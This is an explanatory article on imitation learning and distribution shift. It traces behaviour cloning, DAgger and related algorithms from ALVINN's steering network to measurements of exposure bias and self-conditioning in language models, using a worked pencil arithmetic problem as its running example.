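# Expert labelling for imitation learning under distribution shift, and what replaces it in language models

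## Imitation learning and distribution shift when the output is text

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task by copying an expert, which may be a person, a program or another model. It suits tasks that are easy to show but hard to specify. Most adults can drive, for example, but hardly anyone could write a formula that scores every possible way of driving down a road. The learner copies imperfectly, and in a task with many steps, a small error changes the situation it faces at the next step. It can then end up in situations the expert never encountered, where it has no example to follow. Language models face this problem too, because they write text one small piece at a time and take what they have already written as input for the next piece.

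### Learning to steer

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. He trained the first version, described in *ALVINN*, on 1,200 simulated road scenes. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how he then trained the network on real driving. A person drove the van for about five minutes while the network trained on camera images, each shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels and paired with the direction in which the person was steering at that moment.

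This van illustrates most of the field's terms. A *state* is everything the learner bases its choice on, here one small image. An *action* is what it chooses, here one of 30 steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. A *policy* is a rule that gives every possible action a probability in each state. The driver is the *expert*, and an *expert label* is the expert's action in a given state, used as the training target for that state. The *horizon* is the number of actions in one episode. ALVINN processed 25 images a second, so a half-mile run at the van's top speed of 20 miles per hour would have a horizon of about 2,250.

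Pomerleau's basic scheme is an instance of *behaviour cloning*, which records what the expert does and fits a policy to the recorded pairs by ordinary supervised learning, without consulting the expert again. Before trying it, he saw that a competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the recording contains no images taken near the edge and no labels for what to do there. The network will sometimes stray towards the edge when it drives by itself, and it then needs those labels.

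Pomerleau created the missing states with software that shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be off-centre or at an angle. A simple steering model labelled each new image with the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reported that the shifted images eliminated the problem. ALVINN was therefore trained on examples of returning to the road, contrary to the common account, which is true only of the plain scheme without these images. The method worked because both the new state and the right action in it could be calculated from geometry.

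*Distribution shift* here means the difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner encounters in use. In the plain scheme, the training data held views from the middle of the road, but in use the network also encountered views from wherever else it might steer the van. Weather or an unfamiliar road can also shift the states. Imitation is peculiar in that the learner's own actions cause part of the shift.

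### The same terms for text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the usual description of writing as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old one with that token appended. The episode ends when the model produces an end-of-sequence token. The language model is the policy, since it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary given the text so far, which is called the *prefix*.

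Generating text differs from driving in two ways. Appending a given token to a given prefix always produces the same next state, with no element of chance. Also, every token stays in the prefix until the answer ends, so the model cannot remove a wrong one, whereas a van that drifts left can steer back to the middle, where the view through the windscreen is the same as if it had never drifted.

The running example is a word problem. A school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils, keeps 158 pencils in reserve and shares the rest equally among 5 classes. How many pencils does each class get? A model writes out a solution of about 400 tokens. At token 60 it writes 398 for the product of 17 and 24, which is 408. It then chooses the remaining 340 tokens in states that contain the wrong number. If all its later arithmetic is correct, it has 240 pencils to share and answers 48 instead of 50.

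### Next-token prediction as behaviour cloning

Suppose a person has also written a solution to the pencil problem. Call the prompt $x$ and the person's tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The probability that the model would produce exactly this text splits into one factor per token:

$$\pi_\theta(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Training on $n$ human-written texts then means finding the parameters that minimise

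$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log \pi_\theta\big(y^i_t \mid x^i, y^i_{<t}\big)$$

This quantity is the *log-loss*. A human token adds 0.69 to it if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01.

Each term in the sum pairs a state, the prefix $(x^i, y^i_{<t})$, with its expert label, the token $y^i_t$ that the writer put next. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) treats next-token prediction as behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) derives the same equivalence for *teacher forcing*, the older name for training a text model with the true previous words as its input. A written solution of 400 tokens therefore provides 400 labelled states, with no labelling needed beyond writing it.

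In pretraining, where a model trains on huge amounts of existing text, the "expert" is whoever wrote each document. The definition in Foster and colleagues does not require the expert to be good at the task. The expert also need not be consistent. A writer who reaches "each class gets" could continue in several sensible ways, so the recorded token is a single draw from the writer's policy, and other tokens might have been just as right.

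### What changes when the model writes

Every prefix in the log-loss came from the human writer. When the model generates, it conditions on its own tokens instead. Arora and colleagues put the two situations side by side by keeping one measure of error and changing only where the states come from. Let $\ell(\pi, s)$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities and the expert's in state $s$. (They use the expected logarithm of the ratio between the expert's probability and the model's, which is zero where the two agree and which changes the log-loss only by a constant.) Let $d^{\,t}_{E}$ be the distribution of states at step $t$ when the expert writes, and $d^{\,t}_{\pi}$ the same when the model writes. Then

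$$L_{\text{train}}(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\,t}_{E}}\big[\ell(\pi,s)\big], \qquad L_{\text{use}}(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\,t}_{\pi}}\big[\ell(\pi,s)\big]$$

Training lowers the first, but the quality of the text a user gets depends on the second. The gap between $d_{E}$ and $d_{\pi}$ is again distribution shift, which in text generation is called *exposure bias*. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, defined exposure bias as the result of exposing a model only to training data and never to its own predictions.

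The distribution shift here depends on how common prefixes with this sort of fault, a confidently stated wrong product in the middle of a worked solution, are in training compared with use. A prefix being new to the model is not enough, because almost any 60-token prefix is new, including those people write. How much harm the mismatch does is a separate, empirical question, and Arora and colleagues found that researchers disagree about it.

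The second loss is hard to measure because it needs the expert's choice after prefixes that no expert wrote. To estimate it, Arora and colleagues had to use another language model in place of the expert. Recorded text cannot supply these choices, as an example from Ranzato and colleagues shows. They discuss an earlier training method that fed a model some of its own words as input but kept the recorded words as targets. If the recorded sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk", the next recorded word is "walk", so the method trains the model to say it twice. The effect is worse in the pencil problem, where a recorded solution gives 250 as the result of the subtraction. Using 250 as the target after a prefix that ends in "398 − 158 =" would train the model to write a false equation that happens to lead to the right answer.

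Pomerleau could calculate a correct label for a displaced camera image. For text, Ranzato and colleagues judged it generally intractable to compute the best next word after whatever the model has written, so a person or another model has to supply that word. DAgger, a 2011 algorithm, addresses this need directly by collecting expert labels for the states the learner itself reached.

*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) counts data as *on-policy* only when its states come from the current version of the learner. Text from an earlier version was on-policy when it was collected, but stops being so as training continues. Having the learner add a new token to a prefix from another source does not make the data on-policy either, because the prefix is the state and the learner did not produce it.

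### How large an action is

So far, an action has meant one token. Researchers also define an action for the same model as a whole turn in a conversation or a whole answer, and the meaning of "state" changes with the definition.

| One action | The state | What follows the action | Horizon in the pencil problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token | The prompt and all tokens so far | The same text, one token longer | About 400 |
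| A turn | The conversation so far, including the latest message | A reply from a user or a tool, then the next turn | 1, or more if a pupil asks follow-up questions |
| A whole answer | The prompt | Nothing: the episode is over | 1 |

*ATPO* (2026), which deals with medical dialogue, uses the first two sizes together, treating each turn as a large action made up of small ones. The state before each turn is the history of the exchange plus the user's new query. As *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out, each state within a response is the previous one plus a token, whereas between responses a whole block of text arrives from outside. The model does not choose that text but does affect it, since a pupil who has read "48" will ask about 48.

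This influence disappears when each action is a whole answer to a single prompt. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *SeeUPO* that the task then reduces to a *contextual bandit*, a decision problem in which the learner sees a situation, acts once, and has no effect on which situation comes next. Users supply the prompts, which may differ between training and use, but the learner's mistakes don't cause that difference. On this description, the false 398 is part of one bad action rather than a step into a bad state.

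The model still generates its answer token by token, so treating the whole answer as one action only moves the difficulty from the states to the actions. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are $10^{1600}$ possible texts of 400 tokens. But this treatment does change how well a recorded solution serves as a label. If an action is a whole answer, a human solution to the pencil problem is a proper expert label for the prompt, which is the state the learner will face. At the level of tokens, the same solution labels 400 states, which the learner leaves as soon as its own text differs from the person's.

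### Four kinds of help

An expert who wants to help the model with its slip at token 60 could supply:

- the next token: the expert reads the problem and the model's 60 tokens, and gives token 61;
- a corrected continuation: the expert keeps the 60 tokens and writes the rest, repairing the error on the way;
- a fresh solution: the expert ignores the attempt and writes a complete answer from the problem alone;
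- a verdict on two attempts: the expert reads two of the model's solutions and says which is better.

Under the textbook definition, the expert label is the next token, which is an odd thing to ask a person to provide. The expert cannot delete the 398 that is already written, so the best available token may be a "wait" that opens a correction, and that token alone conveys very little of what the expert knows.

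A corrected continuation provides much more information. *DTDD* (2026) keeps the learner's text up to a certain point, has the expert, a stronger "teacher" model, write the rest, and applies behaviour cloning to the teacher's part. By the strict standard for on-policy data, only the first token of the continuation labels a state that the learner reached by itself, because every later token follows a prefix that the teacher partly wrote.

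The fresh solution is a *demonstration*. It provides a full set of labelled states, but none of them will contain 398 unless the expert makes the same slip. The verdict is used to build *preference data*. It applies to text that the model wrote, including the 398, but it contains no action to copy, because someone who prefers the attempt that ends in 50 has not said where the other one went wrong.

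## DAgger: asking an expert about the states the learner visits

In DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, the expert supplies the next action for states that the learner reached by itself. This is the most literal of the four kinds of help. These labels usually cost more than a recording of an expert at work. The argument for collecting them anyway starts from a bound on how badly behaviour cloning can do.

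### Where the square comes from

Suppose each step of an episode has a cost between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be the expected total over $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits. A researcher would estimate it on recordings kept back from training. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that a cloned policy satisfies

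$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ counts the steps at which the learner can make its first mistake, and the other counts the steps that mistake can affect. The lecture notes *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Bagnell, Duisterhof and colleagues, 2025) derive the sum. A mistake at step $h$ has probability $\varepsilon$ and may take the learner to states where it has no examples. In the worst case, it then errs at all $T-h$ remaining steps, and summing over every $h$ gives $\varepsilon T(T-1)/2$. The full $T^2\varepsilon$ is also possible, because $\varepsilon$ is an average over steps. If all the error falls on the first step, the learner makes a mistake there with probability $T\varepsilon$ and may then err for the entire episode.

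Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, where they introduced DAgger, cite an example by Kääriäinen that is closer to text. A model predicts a sequence one output at a time, using the previous output as input. Its error rate is $\varepsilon$ when that input is correct. When it has to use its own outputs, the expected number of mistakes can be

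$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{2}$$

Suppose $T = 500$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$. On correct prefixes, the model makes $500 \times 0.001 = 0.5$ mistakes on average. On its own prefixes, it makes an average of $250 - 158.3 + 0.5 = 92.2$, where the middle term is $(1 - 0.998^{501})/0.004 \approx 0.6332/0.004 = 158.3$. The general bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is 250. For 50 outputs, the same formula gives 1.2 mistakes, so the sequence of 500 has about 75 times as many mistakes despite being only ten times as long.

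The formula fits a sequence built from two symbols, where a rule determines each symbol from the one before and the model misapplies the rule once in a thousand steps. After a mistake, the model applies the rule correctly to a wrong symbol, so its output stays wrong until another mistake happens to correct it. The pencil solution goes wrong in much the same way after 398. These are worst cases, and Foster and colleagues have since disputed that cloning has to be so much worse than interactive training.

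### Two forerunners

The obvious remedy is to train on the states the learner visits, but those depend on a policy that does not exist until training is over. In 2010 Ross and Bagnell proposed *forward training*, which trains a separate policy for each time step, in order. The first policy learns the expert's first action. That policy then takes the first step, the expert's choices at the second step train a second policy, and so on to step $T$. Bagnell (2015) points out in *An Invitation to Imitation* that each policy then faces the same distribution of states in use as in training, and that later policies can learn to repair the errors of earlier ones. However, training cannot be stopped early, and the number of policies grows with the number of steps, so a 400-token answer would take 400 models.

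Their other proposal, SMILe, starts with the expert in full control and in each round shifts a little probability to a newly trained policy. It resembles SEARN, which Daumé, Langford and Marcu had developed for *structured prediction*, where the output has many connected parts, such as the letters of a word. Both methods end with a controller that picks one of many policies at random at every step. Ross and colleagues objected that some of these policies are worse than others and that the controller may be unstable. SMILe's guarantee also requires a number of rounds on the order of $T^2 \log T$.

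### The algorithm line by line

DAgger produces a single policy for all steps, and the procedure is short:

1. Start with an empty dataset $D$ and any policy $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, form the mixture $\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi_E + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert. At each step the expert's action takes effect with probability $\beta_i$, and the learner's otherwise.
3. Run the mixture for one or more episodes and record every state it visits. Such a run is called a *rollout*.
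4. Have the expert label all of those states, including the ones where the learner's action took effect.
5. Add the labelled states to $D$.
6. Train the next policy, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on the whole of $D$ by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After $N$ rounds, compare the policies on validation data and keep the best.

Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, so the first round records the expert and trains a cloned policy. In the simplest version, $\beta$ is zero afterwards. It can also shrink gradually, for instance by half each round, to keep early policies, which make many mistakes, from filling the dataset with states that a better policy never visits. The `imitation` software library implements this by sending the expert's action to the environment with probability $\beta$ and storing the expert's action either way.

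With $\beta$ at zero, the learner does not follow the expert's advice while it acts. In the pencil problem, the model would write its whole 400-token solution, including the false 398, and the expert would then give the next token for each of the 400 prefixes. After "398" the label might be "wait", but the next prefix contains whatever the model wrote instead, and the expert has to label that prefix too. One round on one problem yields 400 labels, many of them for prefixes that already contain the mistake.

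Step 5 keeps the old data because a policy trained only on the latest data could forget how to handle states from earlier rounds.

### Recoverability

Suppose the result is a policy whose probability of disagreeing with the expert is $\varepsilon$ on the states it visits itself. Ross and colleagues proved that

$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. This quantity measures *recoverability*, and a small $u$ means that mistakes are easy to repair.

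The proof starts with an episode in which the expert chooses every action, then replaces the expert with the learner one step at a time. The learner chooses the first action, then the first two, and so on until it chooses them all. Each replacement hands one action to the learner while the expert still chooses every later action, so it raises the expected cost by at most $u$ times the probability that the two disagree at that step. After $T$ replacements, the total increase is at most $uT\varepsilon$.

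Bagnell and colleagues compare walking across a wide, flat field with walking along a mountain ridge. Misstepping one time in ten does little harm on the field but could be fatal on the ridge. With $T = 500$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, a $u$ of 5 limits the extra cost to 2.5. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the episode whatever the expert does, $u$ grows in proportion to $T$. At $u = 500$, the limit is 250, the same as for cloning.

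An expert who takes over the pencil solution at token 61 can add a sentence correcting the product to 408 and then continue. If the model has already written "48" and ended its answer, the expert can no longer correct it.

DAgger may be unnecessary even when $u$ is small. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) classifies problems by whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and which states the expert visits. If the learner can represent the policy, enough recordings will drive $\varepsilon$ to zero and cloning succeeds. If it cannot, and it reaches states the expert never visits, only further questions to the expert can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case. In intermediate problems, the learner cannot copy the expert perfectly but visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the expert does. The extra cost of cloning is then at most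 $TCu\varepsilon$, and the paper's method, ALICE, removes the factor $C$ by combining the old recordings with a simulator. Spencer and colleagues also found that plain cloning did very well on the benchmarks then in common use, so an interactive method's success on them was poor evidence that it was needed.

### Why retraining on all the data works

The $uT\varepsilon$ bound assumes a policy that agrees with the expert on the states it visits. It isn't obvious that DAgger will find one, because every new policy visits new states. Ross and colleagues addressed this with a result from *online learning*, which studies a learner that chooses a policy in each round before seeing that round's loss. The losses may change arbitrarily between rounds. The learner's *regret* is its average loss minus that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight, and a *no-regret* method brings this difference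 to zero as the number of rounds grows.

Retraining on all the data collected so far selects the policy that would have done best over all past rounds. This strategy is no-regret when the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means that it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. In DAgger, the loss in round $i$ is the disagreement between policy $i$ and the expert on the states that policy $i$ produced, so the average loss is the average error of the policies on their own states. If some policy could fit all the collected labels with error $\varepsilon$, that average must approach $\varepsilon$ or a lower value, and at least one policy in the sequence is no worse than the average.

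Bagnell concludes that either the collected labels become too hard for any available policy to fit, or one of the policies trained along the way matches the expert with only about $T\varepsilon$ errors. That policy may not be the last one, which is why step 7 compares them, though he adds that taking the last one usually works well enough. Each round also changes the dataset less than the one before. If all rounds are the same size, the twentieth makes up only 5% of the data collected so far.

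The guarantee has conditions that practical systems do not meet. Neural networks do not have strongly convex losses, and in 2015 Bagnell knew of formal results only for simpler learners such as linear predictors, although DAgger had worked well with other learners. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, even with unlimited episodes in each round. Mixing in expert actions delays the guarantee further because, under the proof, the mixture's states count as close to the learner's only once $\beta$ falls below $1/T$. If the horizon is 500 and $\beta$ starts at 1 and halves each round, $\beta$ first falls below that threshold in round ten.

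### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on two video games and a reading task, with 20 rounds in each.

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the learner steered a kart around a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. The learner set the steering five times a second, using a linear function of the screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. The expert was a human player, who could label states by moving a joystick while watching the screen. Each round was one lap and gave about 1,000 labels, so at five labels a second all 20 rounds come to little more than an hour of play.

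Training on more of the expert's laps did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were all alike and contained few examples of recovering from mistakes. The cloned policy fell three or four times a lap, according to Bagnell. SMILe's policy still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

For Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the consequences of future moves exactly. Labelling therefore required only computing time, and Ross and colleagues collected 5,000 labels per round. The learner chose which of four buttons to press from features of the screen and its recent history. The stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. With DAgger, Mario travelled an average of 2,980 units when the expert acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when $\beta$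 halved each round.

The cloned policy did much worse, partly because Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings never showed how to get clear from right beside it. Pomerleau had foreseen this gap in the data with his van, but DAgger filled it with states the learner had reached rather than calculated ones. Ross and colleagues suspected that a little help from the expert gave slightly better results because it freed Mario in the early rounds and so produced more varied data. But they had tried nine decay rates for $\beta$ and reported the best, so a lead of 50 units is weak evidence that mixing in the expert's actions helps.

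The reading task is closest to text generation. The learner identified the letters of handwritten words from left to right, using its own guess at the previous letter as part of its input. The dataset had about 6,600 words and 52,000 characters. Each tenth of the data served in turn as the test set, and the learner trained on the rest. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter, as in teacher forcing, raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger raised it to 85.5%. SEARN did about as well as DAgger here, and Ross and colleagues think this is because the learner's own choices affect only a small part of its input.

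In this task, the dataset's correct labels served as the expert. The correct label for the next image doesn't depend on what the learner guessed for the previous letter, so the dataset already contains a label for every state the learner can reach. In free text, the correct next token depends on what the model has already written, so once it has written 398, the recorded tokens are no longer a correct continuation.

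Later work applied DAgger outside games. Bagnell describes a drone that learned to fly through a dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot, using the pilot's sideways velocity commands as labels. Its failures came largely from its narrow field of view. The drone would dodge a tree, lose sight of it, and hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. Bagnell thought some form of memory offered the best hope of fixing this, since the pilot's corrections could not give the controller information about a tree that was no longer in view.

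### Asking what an action costs

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, show how this can fail when a car learns to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert holds the wheel straight, which is easy to copy. A learner that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore agree with the expert almost all the time.

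AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate) collects costs where DAgger collects correct actions. The learner acts until a randomly chosen step and tries some action there, then the expert finishes the episode. The total cost from that step on, the *cost-to-go*, becomes the label for that action in that state. The learner is trained to choose actions with a low cost-to-go, and as in DAgger, the data accumulate from round to round. After enough rounds, the learner's extra cost is at most $T$ times its average error, where error now means the cost a better action would have saved. Driving off the cliff therefore adds far more to the error than a harmless disagreement with the expert, which adds almost nothing.

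SEARN had also used costs. In its original form, the current learner finishes the episode, but in practice people often let the expert finish because that was easier. AggreVaTe's analysis gave this shortcut a theoretical basis.

Collecting this information takes a lot of expert work. An expert following DAgger labels all $T$ states of an episode, but AggreVaTe may need an entire episode to get one number. To find the cost of a single choice for token 61 in the pencil problem, the expert would have to write the remaining 340 or so tokens, then repeat this for each alternative. Ross and Bagnell suggested using DAgger to get a reasonable policy and AggreVaTe only to refine it.

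A very good expert can also mislead the learner. Suppose there are two roads, a short one along a narrow ridge and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the ridge without trouble, so its cost-to-go is lower by that road. AggreVaTe will therefore steer the learner onto the ridge even if no policy available to the learner can stay on it. The learner will eventually fall, even though it could have managed the safe road.

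### Letting a person decide when to take over

DAgger has a further problem when the expert is human, because people steer by watching how the vehicle responds. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that drivers whose commands have no effect give poor labels because they lack this feedback. If control switches at random between the driver and the learner, the driver may perceive a lag in the steering and overcorrect.

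In the human-gated version, the learner drives until a person judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes the wheel, returns the car to safety and hands back control. Only these recoveries, which are analogous to corrected continuations in language models, enter the dataset.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked vehicles. Each method started with 10,000 recorded labels and received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the test drives, the cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, DAgger's policy did each once, and the human-gated policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are too small to prove much. In simulation, where they could run more tests, the human-gated method also learned faster and more steadily than DAgger.

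In other variants, the learner helps determine when the expert steps in. EnsembleDAgger trains several networks and lets the learner act only while their outputs agree closely enough. In Confidence-Based Autonomy, the person can intervene at will, and the learner can request a demonstration when its confidence is low. Kelly and colleagues avoided such requests because these requests bring back the switching that disturbs human drivers. Their scheme relies instead on the person's attention, and they warn that it does not suit tasks in which a human expert cannot quickly recognise and react to an unsafe situation.

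## How much harm distribution shift does in language models

The bounds that motivate DAgger describe the worst case, and language models may do far better than that. If so, distribution shift is a minor problem for them, and expert labels on a model's own text are an expensive way to fix it.

A model has many chances to go wrong in a long text, even without distribution shift. If it gets each step right with probability 0.99, whatever it wrote before, it has about an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. Distribution shift does further harm if mistakes in the text make new ones more likely. Experimenters therefore have to separate this extra harm from the ordinary risk of a long task.

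### Early measurements

By the late 2010s researchers had proposed many training methods to fix exposure bias, but hardly anyone had measured how serious it was. In *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured it by giving a language model the opening of a Wikipedia article, followed by a prefix of 20 to 100 words that came either from the article or from the model itself. The model then wrote another 10 or 20 words. If exposure bias were serious, the article's prefixes should lead to clearly better continuations than the model's own, and the difference should grow with the length of the prefix.

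Neither happened. One of their scores was BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with real text. They divided the score after real prefixes by the score after the model's own prefixes, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio was 0.998 for prefixes of 20 words and 1.003 for prefixes of 100, each with a margin of 0.005. The largest effect was on a measure of variety, whose ratio rose from 1.002 to 1.010.

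These scores don't measure whether a continuation fits its prefix, so He and colleagues also compared the model's next-word probabilities with the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for human text, so they used text from an existing language model as the "real" text. The tested model's distance from the true probabilities was at most about 3% larger after its own prefixes than after real ones, with no upward trend as the prefixes got longer.

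They also shuffled the words in some prefixes, which did make the model's output worse. In an earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), the BLEU ratio was 1.059 after 20 shuffled words and 1.102 after 60. But even after 120 shuffled words about an air force officer, the model wrote fluent sentences about a wing commander. They called this *self-recovery* and suggested that it counteracts exposure bias.

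In this test, the text recovered its fluency. In the pencil problem, "398 − 158 = 240" is as fluent as the correct equation, and the subtraction is correct given the wrong product. A test of fluency would therefore miss the error, although the pupil still gets the wrong answer.

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, tended to repeat the same phrase indefinitely under *greedy decoding*, which always chooses the most probable next token. Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, found such loops in 93% of its greedy outputs. They reasoned that if exposure bias causes the loops, the model must make mistakes before a loop begins, and those mistakes must put it in a state unlike any that real text produces.

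To check for early mistakes, Chiang and Chen took 50 pairs of passages, each with a real continuation and the one GPT-2 wrote before it began to loop, and tried to tell which was which. They were right 78% of the time, and 92% when the passage included the first instance of the repeated part. GPT-2's internal activations had also moved away from those real text produces. Chiang and Chen concluded that exposure bias is probably part of the cause. Their two conditions are necessary for that explanation but don't prove it, since something else could produce both the odd text and the loops.

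Arora and colleagues then measured how errors add up over longer texts. They used the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 as the learner, and a copy of GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia articles as the expert. The learner continued 20,000 Wikipedia prompts of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens. Arora and colleagues added up the learner's error on its own prefixes and compared this total with the total it would have reached at the error rate measured on the expert's prefixes. They attributed the excess to exposure bias.

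| How GPT-2 chose its tokens | Excess error | Four-token sequences that were repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The most probable token each time | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search, which keeps the five best partial texts | 70% | 81% |
| At random, following its own probabilities | 39% | 19% |
| At random, with the probabilities flattened (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 16% |
| At random among the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 17% |
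| At random among the tokens that make up the top 94% of probability | 49% | 22% |

Only 3% of four-token sequences in human text were repeats. Arora and colleagues suggest that some randomness keeps the model away from prefixes that lead to a loop. The excess also grew almost in proportion to the text's length, so the total error grew faster than the length.

*Perplexity*, the usual measure of a language model's quality, does not capture this growth because it is calculated from the average log-loss on recorded text, where every prefix comes from a human writer. Across different text lengths, the logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity correlated at 0.9997 with its error per token on the expert's prefixes, but at only 0.40 with its error per token on its own prefixes. The table also shows this, since all six rows come from one model with one perplexity.

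GPT-2's errors accumulated far less than the classical bound allows, although Arora and colleagues describe the growth as near-quadratic. An excess of 70% means that the total error was 1.7 times what it would have been without accumulation. For texts of about 500 tokens, the bound allows a factor of about 500.

The measurement also depends on the stand-in expert, a copy of GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia. Its training text contained few endlessly repeating passages, so its probabilities may be poor in the states where the test relies on them most. The learner had no extra training on Wikipedia, so some of the excess may come from its drift towards the style of ordinary web pages.

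This may partly explain why He and colleagues found almost nothing while Arora and colleagues found 39% for the same way of sampling. He and colleagues trained their model on the same kind of text they tested it on, and used prefixes of at most 100 words. Their measures of distance also have a maximum, which limits how much one state can add to the average. Arora and colleagues used the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, which has no maximum, so a few states where the learner's and expert's probabilities differ greatly can account for much of the total.

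### Planting mistakes in the context

These studies used small models and open-ended prose, in which a "mistake" is hard to define. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave newer models a task with one right answer at every step. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and states the new total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning.

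Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to the total it last stated, even when that total was wrong. If the total should be 40 but the model has written 38, and the next word is worth 5, 43 counts as correct. A mistake therefore doesn't automatically make later turns wrong, and any fall in accuracy must come from new mistakes.

They tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give a 50% chance, but the model began well above this, so its accuracy must have fallen in later turns.

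A longer context could cause such a fall even if everything in it were correct. To separate the effect of length from that of errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when the history had no errors, so length alone does some harm. It fell further as they added more errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

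This is closer to a controlled test of distribution shift than the earlier studies were, because only the mistakes in the prefix vary while the context length, task and model stay the same. But the planted errors are artificial, and a model's natural mistakes may follow a different pattern.

Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories containing mistakes. Three with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507) were almost perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but all three became less accurate as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of its context, and the most likely continuation of a history full of wrong totals is another wrong total. A larger model may be better at picking up that pattern.

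If they are right, an unfamiliar state is only part of the problem. The training text includes plenty of writing by people who make mistakes, and a prefix with several errors suggests that one of those people is writing. A model that continues with more errors is then imitating its training text faithfully. A competent expert would not continue that way, and their label for that state would provide a better continuation.

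Only the Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode avoided the effect. They write out long working before each answer, and their developers trained them to do so with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts when they succeed. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Asking ordinary models to write out their working did not prevent the effect.

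Sinha and colleagues give two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may make a model focus less on continuing its context and more on getting the task right. Deleting a thinking model's working from earlier turns, which is standard practice, may also reduce the influence of its old answers. The working they inspected never referred back to those answers. They also found that removing older turns from the context reduced the effect in ordinary models. This suits a running total, where only the latest value matters, but many tasks depend on information from earlier turns.

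Telling the models to check their earlier answers worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the checking used up their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

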